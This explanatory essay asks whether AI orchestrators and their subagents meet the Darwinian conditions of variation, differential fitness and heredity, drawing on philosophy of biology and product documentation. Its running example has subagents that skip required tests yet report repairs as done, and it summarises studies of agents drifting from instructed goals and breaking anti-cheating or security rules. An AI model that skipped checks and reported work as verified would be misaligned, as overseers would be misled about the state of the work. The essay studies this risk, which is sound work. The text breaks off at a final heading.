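# Do AI orchestrators and their subagents meet the conditions for Darwinian selection?

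## What is an orchestrator with subagents, and what does natural selection require?

An orchestrator is an AI agent that creates, or spawns, other agents, assigns them work and uses what they return. These other agents are its subagents. An agent here is a language model running in a loop. The model reads a text, chooses an action such as editing a file or running a command, reads the result, and continues until it has completed the task. Orchestrators suit jobs that are too long or too broad for a single agent, and by late 2026 the largest of these systems ran thousands of agents at once.

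Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common in a population because their bearers leave more offspring. Charles Darwin described it in plants and animals, but it does not require cells or genes by definition, and biologists and philosophers have long applied it to other things that multiply and vary. Orchestrators and their subagents look like a candidate because agents are created in large numbers, they do not all behave alike, some can create further agents, and most stop work within hours. If they meet the conditions for natural selection, an agent that has departed from its instructions could multiply at the expense of agents that follow theirs, without anyone intending it. If they do not, "evolution" is only a loose comparison, and people worried about misbehaving agents should look for the danger elsewhere.

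### One run, step by step

A run covers one task, from when the orchestrator starts until its last subagent finishes. It begins when a person or another program gives the orchestrator the task. The orchestrator reads the task, looks over the material and splits the work into parts.

For each part of the task, the orchestrator spawns a subagent from a template, a stored definition that holds the subagent's standing instructions, its list of tools and the choice of model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a template is a short text file. A header gives the name, a description and optional settings, and the text below it becomes the standing instructions. The orchestrator then writes a brief, which tells the subagent what to do. The brief matters because, according to Anthropic's documentation, an ordinary subagent starts without the orchestrator's conversation or the files the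 orchestrator has already read. What the orchestrator has learned reaches the subagent through the brief or through files that both can open.

The subagent works in its own context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. The window fills up with tool results, such as file contents, error messages and test output. When the subagent finishes, it sends back a report, usually a summary, and stops. Anthropic, describing a research system with the same design, compares this process to compression, since each subagent reads a lot and passes on only the part that matters. The orchestrator reads the reports and either sends out another round of subagents or assembles the result.

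Two subagents in the same run normally have the same weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, and these do not change during the run. Subagents made from the same template also have the same standing instructions and tools. Each has its own brief, context and tool results. Any difference in how they behave must therefore come from the text each one receives or from randomness in how a language model picks its next word.

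Suppose an orchestrator has ten subagents repairing a large program, each working on one part. Their shared template includes an instruction to run the tests after every change and report the results. Eight do so, but two have begun to skip the tests, and they report a repair as done after only editing the code and reading it over. These two are variants, meaning agents that differ from the others in a trait that could be passed on. More specifically, they are drifted variants, because their behavior has moved away from their template, even though their weights are the same as those of the other eight.

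Two of the team's ten agents skip tests, and that share could rise without natural selection. The other eight might each run into the same slow tests and start skipping them independently, or the orchestrator might change the template so that more agents skip tests. Natural selection would require the share to rise because test-skipping agents leave more descendants than careful ones do, and those descendants skip tests too.

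The example is small by current standards. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a comparable job in which 16 agents worked on one shared codebase. They wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the core of the Linux operating system. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000.

### What current products allow

A setting determines whether a subagent can spawn subagents of its own, and developers have chosen different values for it. In Claude Code, subagents can by default spawn others up to three layers below the main conversation. The software withholds the spawning tool in the third layer, so an ordinary subagent there has to do its work itself. Users can change the limit or remove the tool from a single template. By default, the software blocks new subagents while 20 are running, but Anthropic sets no cap on the total number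 a session can create.

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had stricter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, in June 2026 the default depth was one, so the main session could spawn subagents but they could not spawn any of their own. Up to six agent threads could be open at once. OpenAI advised most users to keep the default depth because a higher value could turn a broad instruction to delegate into "repeated fan-out", making the use of money and computing resources hard to predict. An evolutionary biologist would also want to know how many further agents each agent produces.

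A few months later, OpenAI listed a cap on open threads among the settings for subagents but no longer listed one on depth. A post on the Chinese developer site CSDN reproduces what appears to be the text that a newer version of Codex gives the model along with the spawning tool. According to that text, a spawned agent has the same tools as its parent and "the ability to spawn its own subagents". A repost is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the missing depth setting. If the text is accurate, Codex went from forbidding subagents of subagents by default to permitting them within one summer.

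OpenClaw, another agent system, has the loosest defaults. Its manual section *Nested sub-agents and authentication* lists a maximum delegation depth of five and a limit of five active children per agent. If every agent used its full allowance, a single main agent would have 5 subagents in the first layer below it, then 25, 125, 625 and 3,125 in the next four, for a total of 3,905. Other limits in the system would probably stop the growth well before that.

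An agent passes mostly permissions and settings to the subagents it spawns. A Claude Code subagent gets the main conversation's permission rules and, unless someone has specified another model, runs on the model of the agent that spawned it. If the main conversation runs on Opus, a large model, and starts a reviewer on Haiku, a smaller one, any helpers the reviewer spawns run on Haiku by default. Codex subagents likewise take their parent's model, level of reasoning effort and sandbox policy, which sets the files and networks an agent may touch. According to OpenAI, Codex also reapplies permissions the user has changed during the session, even where the subagent's template file sets something else. Some of what a subagent receives therefore comes from its parent's current state rather than from the stored definition.

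Claude Code can also start a subagent as a fork, which copies much more from the parent. A fork starts with the parent's standing instructions, tools, model and entire conversation so far, including any mistaken conclusions or bad habits in it. In current versions, the orchestrator can start forks on its own. A fork cannot fork again, so this kind of copying stops after one step.

After a run ends, Claude Code keeps the subagents' transcripts for 30 days by default, and the orchestrator can resume most finished subagents with their full history, except for two built-in types for searching and planning. *Codex Source Dive (III)*, a developer's reading of the Codex source code, describes a Codex subagent as a persistent child thread rather than a temporary call. Templates also remain after every run. A user can ask Claude to write or edit one, and the next subagent spawned from that file normally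 uses the new version without a restart. Some templates also have a memory folder that later subagents read when they start.

### How large the runs have become

*Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how dozens of agents, steered by one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in September 2026. They worked for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. They used a third as many output tokens, the word fragments in which models write, but they started with 47 lemmas that the earlier run had already proved.

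In September, OpenAI had already announced a run with about ten times as many agents. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, forming a singularity. According to company figures relayed in Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), roughly 10,000 agents ran at once, reaching the solution in about 88 hours and taking another 17 to formalise and verify it in Lean.

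Lo and Zhao compare the search to evolution. In their description, agents generated different approaches to the equations, kept the promising ones and passed useful findings on to later attempts. The things that vary and persist here are the approaches, which can spread through a team even if no agent ever creates another.

The thousand agents on Fermat's theorem come close to being such a team. Martin and colleagues fixed the roster at one lead and 999 helpers, each in its own sandbox. They gave every agent a command line, a file editor, the Lean software, a branch of the shared code and access to a shared database for claiming tasks and leaving notes, but they listed no tool for spawning agents. The lead distributed work among helpers that already existed, so no helper had offspring, however well it did its job. Ten subagents with permission to delegate may give selection more to act on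 than this team of a thousand did.

Hierarchies in which some agents call others are also common for a practical reason. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents cooperate efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with a prompt going in and a response coming out. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear ranking. A designer who acts on this gets short-lived agents with narrow channels between them, which affects how long a variant can last and how much of it can pass to another agent.

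### Lewontin's three conditions

The most widely used test for whether something can evolve by natural selection comes from *The Units of Selection*, a 1970 paper by the American geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin wanted to ask whether selection could also act on molecules, cells or whole populations, so he reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions that are not specific to organisms.

1. Variation: "Different individuals in a population have different morphologies, physiologies, and behaviors".
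2. Differential fitness: these different types have "different rates of survival and reproduction in different environments".
3. Heritable fitness: parents and their offspring resemble each other, on average, in "the contribution of each to future generations".

The medium ground finches that Peter and Rosemary Grant studied on Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos, meet all three conditions. Their beaks differ in depth, which is variation. When the small, soft seeds ran out in the drought of 1977, birds with deep beaks survived more often because they could crack the large, hard seeds that were left. This is differential fitness. The survivors also passed on their beak depth, which is inheritance, so chicks hatched after the drought had deeper beaks, on average, than the population before it.

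Lewontin's third condition requires fitness itself to be heritable, so parents who leave many offspring must have offspring who also leave many. Biologists more often state the condition for a trait, such as beak depth. The two versions agree only as long as the trait keeps its effect on reproduction, which can change with the environment. After heavy rains in the early 1980s, small seeds covered Daphne Major, and finches kept passing deep beaks to their chicks although deep beaks were no longer an advantage. Among agents, a habit might likewise pass from one brief to the next long after the circumstances that favoured it have gone.

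It is easy to find cases in which one condition fails and selection has nothing to work with.

Natural selection cannot occur without variation. A strong dose of antibiotic kills every bacterium in a dish if all are equally vulnerable, but if a few are resistant, they survive and repopulate the dish with resistant descendants. Similarly, ten subagents that all run the tests don't vary in that behavior, though they may vary in other ways.

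Selection cannot act on a trait unless its variants differ in fitness, even if the trait is inherited. Human fingerprint patterns, for example, are partly hereditary, but as far as anyone knows, people with whorls have no more children than people with loops. Whorls may become more or less common by chance, but not through selection.

The third condition, heritability, is the easiest to forget. If a farmer sows genetically identical seeds over a field that is half rich soil and half poor, the plants in the rich soil grow taller and set more seed. The plants therefore meet the first two conditions, because they vary and the variation goes with a difference in reproduction. But if the farmer scatters the new seed over the whole field, the next generation is no taller than the last, because the soil caused the difference in height. The same can happen with a subagent that skips tests only because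 its part of the program has slow ones. If it spawns helpers that work on a part with fast tests, they may not skip them.

A short formula makes the same point. It comes from the equation for evolutionary change that George Price, also in 1970, published in terms of covariance, and it gives the part of the change in a trait's average that is due to selection:

change = V × b × h

V is the variance of the trait among the parents. The slope b measures how steeply the number of offspring, relative to the average, rises with the trait. The slope h measures how closely the offspring's trait follows the parent's. The three are multiplied together, so the product is zero if any of them is zero.

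In the example, an agent that skips tests counts as 1 and an agent that runs them counts as 0. With two in ten skipping, V is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If, for illustration, each agent that skips tests leaves two offspring and each agent that runs them leaves one, the average is 1.2. Dividing by that average gives relative figures of 1.67 and 0.83, and b is the difference between them, 0.83. If offspring copy their parents exactly, h is 1. The product is about 0.13, so the share of agents that skip tests rises from 20 to 33 per cent in one generation. Counting directly gives the same share, since four of the twelve offspring skip tests. If the offspring's conduct did not depend on the parent's, h would be 0 and selection would contribute nothing. The formula leaves out any further change from habits that agents pick up or lose by themselves.

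In a 2007 paper, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith added the requirement that the trait help cause the difference in offspring, not merely occur alongside it. Suppose the two test-skippers spawn the most helpers because they happen to have the largest parts of the program. Test-skipping would then be associated with having more offspring without causing it, and in another run, with the parts assigned differently, test-skippers could just as easily have fewer offspring than the others.

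### Fitness and performance

Fitness here means the expected number of offspring that a variant leaves, so one individual's luck does not change it. If lightning kills one of two identical twins before she has children, the twins still had the same fitness. Similarly, if a power failure cuts off a subagent, that does not show that its variant reproduces badly.

How well an agent does its task is separate from how much it reproduces. A mule is a strong, hardy worker but is almost always sterile. Similarly, the best subagent in a run may find and fix the fault, report and stop without spawning any others, while a confused one may hand its part of the job to five helpers. If spawning counts as reproduction, the confused agent has more offspring. In Claude Code, an agent's ability to spawn depends on the depth limit and the tools its template grants, not on how well it does its task.

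There is often a third quantity between the quality of the work and the number of offspring, which is the quality that the orchestrator perceives. The two subagents that skipped tests probably do worse repairs than the other eight, but they report sooner, and their reports mention no failing tests. An orchestrator that goes by reports alone might rate them highest. If it then reuses the briefs of its highest-rated subagents for the next round, perceived quality influences what gets copied, and the real quality of the repairs has no effect.

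Lo and Zhao reach a related result mathematically. They compare populations that adapt through selection alone with populations whose members also generate variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. If the evaluation has the wrong target, trying more variants brings the population to the wrong behaviour faster, while its measured performance keeps improving. The result applies to orchestrators only if they reproduce and pass on their traits, as Lo and Zhao assume. Their basic model also assumes a link between success and offspring, because an individual whose action suits the environment leaves a fixed number of descendants and any other individual leaves none.

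An orchestrator has no such tie unless someone builds it in or it arises by accident. If the ten subagents aren't allowed to spawn others, and nobody reuses their briefs, transcripts or notes, then all ten have a fitness of zero, both the two that skip the tests and the eight that run them.

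## Has anything reproduced when an orchestrator creates a subagent?

Lewontin's conditions compare offspring with their parents, so we have to identify a parent before we can ask whether test-skipping is inherited. The orchestrator is the obvious candidate, but creating a subagent does not by itself make it a parent in this sense, just as a factory is not the parent of the cars it makes. Programmers do speak of parent and child agents, but they use the words to describe which program started which.

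Godfrey-Smith (2009) offers a better test in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Reproduction produces a new individual, mainly through particular existing individuals of broadly the same kind. This excludes growth, the appearance of something new without definite parents, and the making of waste and artefacts. Godfrey-Smith does not mention cells or genes in the test, and allows that it could apply outside biology.

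When an orchestrator creates a subagent, four things might have reproduced: the running agent, the brief, the template, and the whole arrangement of orchestrator and subagents. Showing whether one of them has reproduced doesn't settle whether the others have.

### The running agent

When an orchestrator creates a subagent, the surrounding software connects a new context window to the model, whose weights sit on servers that many agents use at once. The orchestrator does not copy its weights, and it copies its conversation only when it starts a fork.

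Creating a subagent seems to produce a new individual. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes subagents as "separate agent instances", and one can fail while the others carry on. Their weights may be identical, but copies of one type are still separate things that one can count. Botanists have argued about whether such copies in plants are parts of one individual. The ecologist Daniel Janzen held that all the dandelions descended asexually from one fertilised egg are a single scattered individual, in effect a large tree without a trunk. Godfrey-Smith replies that bacteria would then hardly ever reproduce, because a dividing bacterium produces near-perfect copies of itself, and yet a strain that tolerates a poison plainly spreads by natural selection.

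The philosopher James Griesemer sets a stricter requirement, that offspring be made from parts of their parents. No subagent contains a piece of its orchestrator, so subagents are not offspring on this view. Godfrey-Smith rejects the requirement because retroviruses such as HIV would fail it. The infected cell makes all the parts of a new virus particle, and the old particle determines only their structure. He calls this formal reproduction.

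A thought experiment in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews of the book of the same name (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), comes closer to software. Herb and Alice have their genomes sequenced. A program shuffles the two sequences into virtual sperm and eggs and joins a pair. A laboratory then builds the resulting DNA from scratch and implants it in a human egg. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the baby is the offspring of Herb and Alice, and Godfrey-Smith agreed. According to *Are synthetic genomes parts of a genetic lineage?*, however, the philosopher Monika Piotrowska thinks that DNA made from scratch does not belong to the lineage it was copied from.

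If Godfrey-Smith is right about matter, the harder question is why the offspring resembles the parent. In his account, inheritance is resemblance that the parent causes. An orchestrator and its subagents are very alike because they usually run on the same weights, but the orchestrator did not cause that likeness. Suppose an orchestrator has started skipping tests. It creates a subagent from the unchanged template, with a brief that only names the file to repair, and the subagent runs the tests. For that trait, the subagent is the orchestrator's product and not its offspring. If the brief had also said that tests were unnecessary, and the subagent had skipped them as a result, the orchestrator would have passed on the habit. Whether a running agent reproduces can therefore differ from one spawn to the next, and from one trait to another.

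The software's limits on spawning determine whether the copy can be copied again. A fork is the kind of subagent most like a dividing cell, but it cannot fork again. *How Subagents Work*, an unofficial guide to Claude Code, explains that the software detects a standard passage in the history a fork inherits and blocks any further fork from there.

### The brief

An orchestrator usually writes a subagent's brief from scratch for one job and leaves out much of what it knows. Ahmed, in *Forked Subagents in Claude Code*, complains that the resulting subagents are "confidently wrong about your own session". Such a brief is something the orchestrator makes, as a bird makes a nest, rather than its offspring.

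A brief becomes a parent when an agent that received it writes some of it into the next brief. A language model does the copying by reading one text and writing another, so the brief reproduces indirectly, through an agent. Some organisms also reproduce indirectly. A fern releases spores, and a spore grows into a small, flat plant that looks nothing like a fern. The sex cells of these small plants join to produce the next fern. Godfrey-Smith takes such life cycles to show that parent and offspring need not look alike, as long as the original form returns in a later generation.

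The whole brief is unlikely to recur. Richard Dawkins, the biologist who wrote *The Selfish Gene*, faced the same problem with DNA. In sexual species, paired chromosomes swap pieces, so a long stretch of DNA soon breaks up while a short one often survives intact. Dawkins therefore defined the gene as a stretch that can last enough generations for selection to act on it. Similarly, agents could keep copying a sentence such as "the test suite is slow, so check the change by reading it" for as long as they keep delegating, even if their briefs have nothing else in common.

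### The template

Copying a template looks more straightforward. Anthropic recommends defining a template when a user keeps creating the same kind of subagent with the same instructions. Starting a hundred subagents from one template makes a hundred copies of its text.

All hundred copies, however, come from the stored file rather than from one another. Kim Sterelny and two colleagues, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), insist that each copy must produce another, which is copied in turn. Photocopying a master sheet starts no such chain, because a smudge on the fortieth copy doesn't carry over to the forty-first. Likewise, a subagent that begins to read its instructions loosely doesn't normally change the file from which the software starts the next one.

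Templates do form chains of descent when someone duplicates the file and edits it. A programmer might turn a code reviewer's template into one for a security reviewer, and a colleague might adapt that for another project, with both copies keeping an odd line from the original. This copying requires a file system and someone to decide to make the copy, which could be an agent with permission to write files. Nothing limits the number of generations. A template's offspring are the templates descended from it, so a template that nobody duplicates may start thousands of subagents and have no offspring.

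### The whole arrangement

Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book also sorts reproducers by how they reproduce. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, contains its own machinery for reproducing. A scaffolded reproducer, such as a virus or a gene, depends on machinery outside itself. A collective reproducer, such as an animal, has parts that can themselves reproduce, in this case cells. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, adds that the boundaries are not sharp. Our cells are mostly simple reproducers, but they contain mitochondria, which descend from a bacterium that another cell swallowed and which still divide partly on their own schedule.

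If an orchestrator and its subagents reproduce as a unit, and some of the subagents can spawn other agents, they are a collective reproducer. Godfrey-Smith looks for three features in collective reproducers, each a matter of degree. The life cycle passes through a bottleneck, a narrow stage like the single fertilised egg an animal grows from; some parts specialise in reproduction, as a queen bee does; and the whole is well integrated. An orchestrator's run scores well on the bottleneck, because it starts from one agent and a task, and fairly well on integration, because its members divide the labour. A buffalo herd that grows and then splits scores low on all three.

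Being well organised does not give a team offspring, though. The next run starts from a new task and stored files, and the earlier run normally plays no part in creating it. A team produces another team only if a subagent becomes an orchestrator with its own subagents, and Claude Code's depth limit stops this nesting after a few levels.

An AI system that can't reproduce on its own could still be reproduced by someone outside it. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment on communities of two bacterial strains, one fluorescent green and one red, in 60 wells of a laboratory plate. Every 48 hours the experimenters discarded the 30 communities furthest from an even mix. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each of the other 30 and used each sample to start a new community. The communities couldn't reproduce on their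 own, so the plate and the transfers gave them a way to do it. After 35 rounds the favoured communities were still mixed. In a control where the experimenters chose communities at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well.

A company would be following the same protocol if it kept the better half of its agent teams each week and set up two new teams from the files of each. Rainey expects AI to need little more than this. He imagines a future in which people carry AI devices through life, and the devices reproduce when someone transfers the algorithms from a parent's device to a child's. Agent teams are loosely organized, but that need not rule out selection, since Prieto argues in *Individuality and Selection Redux* that selection can act on things that are not individuals. Whether a team counts as one individual is also a separate question from whether it has offspring.

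### Virus or protein?

The comparison with viruses is the best argument for calling a subagent a scaffolded reproducer. A virus particle cannot copy itself, so the cell it infects copies its genetic material and builds its coat. A subagent that spawns another depends just as heavily on servers, weights and software that are not part of it. Viruses still evolve, so dependence alone cannot disqualify an agent as a reproducer. *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the term to language models and defines a scaffolded agent as one that achieves its goals only through "agentic machinery" that is not its own.

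But a virus also sets off its own copying, because its genes induce the cell to make more of them. An ordinary subagent does nothing to bring about another like itself. The orchestrator starts it from a template when there is a job to assign. That makes the subagent look more like a protein. A cell can read one gene repeatedly to make thousands of protein molecules, which do their work and break down, and normally no protein is the parent of another. *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, 2020) discusses the work of the philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau, who counts protein synthesis as multiplication but not as reproduction, because the producer and the product are different kinds of thing.

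One doubtful exception among proteins is the prion, the agent of mad cow disease. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes others of its type misfold in the same way, but it doesn't create them or determine what they consist of. Godfrey-Smith finds it "very dubious" as a case of reproduction, since it only reshapes something that already exists. A sceptic could describe spawning the same way, as a brief reshaping weights that already exist. The comparison is not quite fair, because spawning leaves the weights unchanged and opens a new context window. As with the prion, though, the parent supplies little, just a piece of text and some settings.

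The text passed between agents may be a better analogue of a virus than the subagents are. When a model carries a sentence from one agent's brief into the next agent's brief, the sentence corresponds to the viral genes and the agents to the infected cells. Such a sentence fits the definition of a scaffolded reproducer better than any subagent does. A subagent fits it only if it can create subagents of its own and passes its own distinctive traits on to them.

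### Subagents without descendants

Under one strict definition, a subagent that cannot create other agents does not count as a reproducer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication*, an earlier version of the same entry, quotes the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith, who say that a reproducer must be a product of reproduction and be able to reproduce.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of self-copying devices, describes two ways Dawkins classified replicators, his term for anything that gets copied. A replicator is active if it influences its own chances of being copied, and passive otherwise. It is also either germ-line, meaning it could be the ancestor of an indefinitely long line of copies, or dead-end. Genes in eggs and sperm are germ-line replicators, while genes in skin cells are dead ends because those cells, however often they divide, leave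 no descendants in the next generation of animals.

A subagent in the first or second layer of a Claude Code session resembles a dividing skin cell. It can spawn others, but by default the line stops at the third layer. A subagent without the spawning tool is more like a mature human red blood cell, which has lost its nucleus and cannot divide. If anything in this system has a parent, such a subagent does, but it has no descendants.

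Cell lines that die with the body can still evolve while it lives. B cells, the immune cells that make antibodies, mutate at a very high rate during an infection. Those that bind the invader multiply, and over time the binding becomes stronger. This improvement is lost when the animal dies, because B cells are not part of the germ line. Selection might likewise occur within a long run with several layers of delegation and end when the run does.

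Dennett and colleagues say that germ cells differ in fitness from the rest of the body because of their location, not any intrinsic property. For subagents, a software setting plays the role of location. According to claudefa.st, an unofficial site about Claude Code, subagents could not spawn their own subagents until version 2.1.172. That update let them become parents without changing the subagents themselves.

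A subagent with no offspring may still have a part in selection. Dawkins called organisms the vehicles of their genes. The philosopher David Hull thought "vehicle" made them sound too passive, and proposed "interactor" for anything that deals with its environment in a way that affects which replicators spread. When a finch on Daphne Major cracks a seed, the bird is the interactor and its genes are the replicators.

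The two subagents that skip tests can be interactors even if neither ever spawns. Suppose the orchestrator rates their reports highly and reuses their briefs, one of which contains the sentence about checking changes by reading. That sentence is an active replicator because what the subagent did with it led to more copies, which a count of the agents' offspring would not include.

The orchestrator does not have to reuse the sentence word for word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for inheritance, Lewontin's conditions require only that offspring tend to resemble their parents, with exact replication a special case. Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave, who write about the origin of life, also argue that Darwinian evolution can happen without a division into replicators and interactors, and that it began before genes existed.

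### Selection without reproduction

Some philosophers think selection can occur without reproduction. Frédéric Bouchard's example is the quaking aspen, a tree that sends up new trunks from a shared root system. A whole grove can be a single organism, and the largest covers more than 100 acres. Bouchard argues that such a grove succeeds by lasting for thousands of years rather than by having offspring. Pierrick Bourrat models populations of "survivors" that never reproduce and differ only in how long they last. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle applies the idea to processes such as the nitrogen cycle, which persists even as the species that perform its steps change.

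The argument matters for agents because Codex and Claude Code can keep subagents available after they finish a task. If users keep some and abandon others, the mix of subagents can change even if no agent creates another.

The standard reply is that a population without births can only shrink. Suppose there are 100 long-lived agents, 20 of which skip tests. Each day users shut down 10 per cent of the test-skippers, whose reports look clean, and 30 per cent of the others, whose reports mention failures. After five days about 12 test-skippers and 13 careful agents remain, so the test-skippers' share has risen from 20 to 47 per cent. After 20 days only two or three agents are left, almost certainly all test-skippers. Differences in survival alone have changed the mix, but the population has nearly died out before one useful change could build on another. Bourrat accepts this and calls the process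 weak selection, though he thinks a large enough population could occasionally evolve an adaptation before it died out.

Papale adds that the aspen is a poor example because trunks that do well give rise to more trunks, so the parts of the grove reproduce even if the whole does not. An agent that fills its context window, writes a summary and carries on from it resembles a caterpillar turning into a butterfly. Godfrey-Smith classes that change as replacement without multiplication, since each individual can have only one successor.

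Papale nevertheless thinks selection doesn't need reproduction, and his argument, which builds on Charbonneau's, is the most useful one for agents. Reproduction keeps a population's numbers up, which Papale calls regeneration, and stops the results of selection from being lost, which he calls memory. Neither regeneration nor memory requires a definite parent. Minimal selection needs only memory and variation that affects fitness, while selection that produces adaptations also needs regeneration.

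Papale illustrates this with a model by the biologist Joan Roughgarden of animals and the microbes that live in them. Animals with helpful microbes reproduce more, but each newborn draws its microbes at random from a common pool rather than inheriting them from a particular parent. In the simulations, animals with many helpful microbes nevertheless become more common. Papale says the idea still needs empirical work.

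Thomas, Capp and colleagues (2026) claim less in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*. They apply persistence to tumours, microbial communities and the chemical networks that preceded life, where lineages are hard to trace. They offer it as a complementary description of such systems rather than a rival causal explanation. That seems the safer reading for agents too, because in any collection the members still present are the ones that lasted, and this explains little without an account of what made them last.

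How common test-skipping becomes among long-lived agents depends heavily on how users replace the ones they shut down. Suppose users keep 100 agents running. If every replacement starts from an unchanged template and runs the tests, only about 12 of the 100 skip tests after five days, even though test-skippers last longer than the rest. If replacements instead pick up their habits from the agents still running, say through shared notes, they skip tests in the same proportion as the survivors do. After five days, 47 of the 100 skip tests, even though no agent is the parent of any other.

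## How do subagents come to differ, and how faithfully are the differences passed on?

The example of the 100 long-lived agents relied on the assumptions that some had begun to skip tests, although all ran on the same weights, and that habits are copied intact. These assumptions correspond to Lewontin's conditions of variation and heredity, and experimenters have measured quite a lot about each.

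### Why agents with the same weights behave differently

The simplest reason subagents differ is chance. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software uses those probabilities to draw one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one. Two subagents with the same brief can therefore write different first sentences, and the difference can grow because each agent's own words stay in its context and influence what it writes next. For example, a subagent that happens to open with a plan to check its work by reading the code is more likely to keep checking that way.

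Subagents' briefs differ because their jobs differ, but orchestrators also add differences by mistake. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) reports that orchestrators in search systems sometimes put unsupported information into the questions they send to subagents. Information about failures can also be lost when subagents report back. If a subagent searches the World Bank's website for a growth figure and doesn't mention that the search failed, the orchestrator may never find out and may send the next subagent to the same place.

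Once they start work, subagents read different files and get different results from their tools. For example, one finds a test suite that finishes in seconds, while another finds one that takes an hour. Offspring that work elsewhere need not share this difference, as with plants in the farmer's field, where half the soil is rich and half is poor.

An agent that works for long enough can also lose part of its instructions. When its context window fills up, the software usually has the model summarize its contents, discards the rest and lets the agent continue from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. According to *Slipstream* (2026), it has become the dominant approach to long tasks, and Anthropic recommends it for some workloads after only 5,000 to 20,000 tokens.

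In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tracked three rules against cheating that coding agents received only once, at the start of a task. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the models were explicitly asked to include constraints that should persist. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out about half a rule per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out 2.73.

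The same team examined 44 real sessions between users and coding agents. Summaries lost 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build and 36 per cent of those about how to work. An instruction about how to work, such as "Run the tests after every change", is fairly safe in a template, because the software in these experiments put the standing instructions back alongside each new summary. It has no such protection in a brief. But an agent that loses a rule does not necessarily break it. Agents can also break rules they still have. In the experiments of Salle and colleagues, cheating began before the first compaction, so the lost rules cannot explain how it started.

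Finally, a subagent may run on a different model. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) describes systems in which an orchestrator had a subagent read documents for it. When both ran on the same strong model, the system made errors at the same rate as that model alone. Across eight pairings, errors rose steadily as the subagent's model got weaker. Subagents in Claude Code run on their parent's model by default, so this kind of difference can be passed on without written instructions.

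### Experiments on goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's departure over time from the goal in its instructions. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The standing instructions set a goal, such as keeping the portfolio's carbon emissions low. Over 30 trading quarters, the agent then read news and emails favouring a competing goal, such as profit, but none ordered it to switch. The drift score is the difference between the share of the budget the agent put into stocks that fitted its goal without this pressure and the share it put into them under pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gave a score of 0.2.

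All four models drifted. When the instructions just told the agent to maximise profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. They fell sharply when an added line said that profit was its only goal and that it should ignore emissions completely.

Agents did worse in a second test, which required them to change course. They pursued one goal as a temporary means and then had to return to their real one. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more they stuck to the temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no measured drift in any of 240 runs, though in the hardest runs it kept some stocks it should have sold.

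To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the temporary phase with an equally long stretch of filler, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's replies in that phase with gibberish, drift increased as the examples accumulated. The agents seemed to be continuing whatever pattern of behavior was in their context. The team calls the evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. It matters for heredity because software can give one agent's context to another.

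Models released later in 2025 drifted much less than earlier models when they worked from their own context. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test on models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and saw practically no drift in 30 steps except in the older GPT-4o mini.

Coding agents have proved easier to sway, at least in one direction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming requests in a row, with a standing rule that favoured one value over another. The code included comments opposing the rule. One rule was to save time by skipping a security check. GPT-5 mini followed it at first, but by the ninth request was breaking it in all ten runs. When the rule was to include the check and the comments favoured speed, the model showed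 no comparable drift. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave way when the comments appealed to security or privacy, values that their training had presumably instilled. A third model, Grok Code Fast 1, sometimes abandoned privacy instead.

Drift of this kind produces variation only temporarily. The variance V in Price's formula is zero when none of the ten runs breaks the rule and peaks at 0.25 when half of them do. By the ninth request, V was zero again because all ten runs had the same outcome.

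The scores cannot be combined into a general rate of goal drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no standard criterion for goal drift, only some early proposals. Even the two investment studies measure it differently. Arike and colleagues added up purchases over the whole test, whereas Menon and colleagues scored the portfolio at each step, so an agent's drift score could return to zero.

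### Copies tend to make the same mistakes

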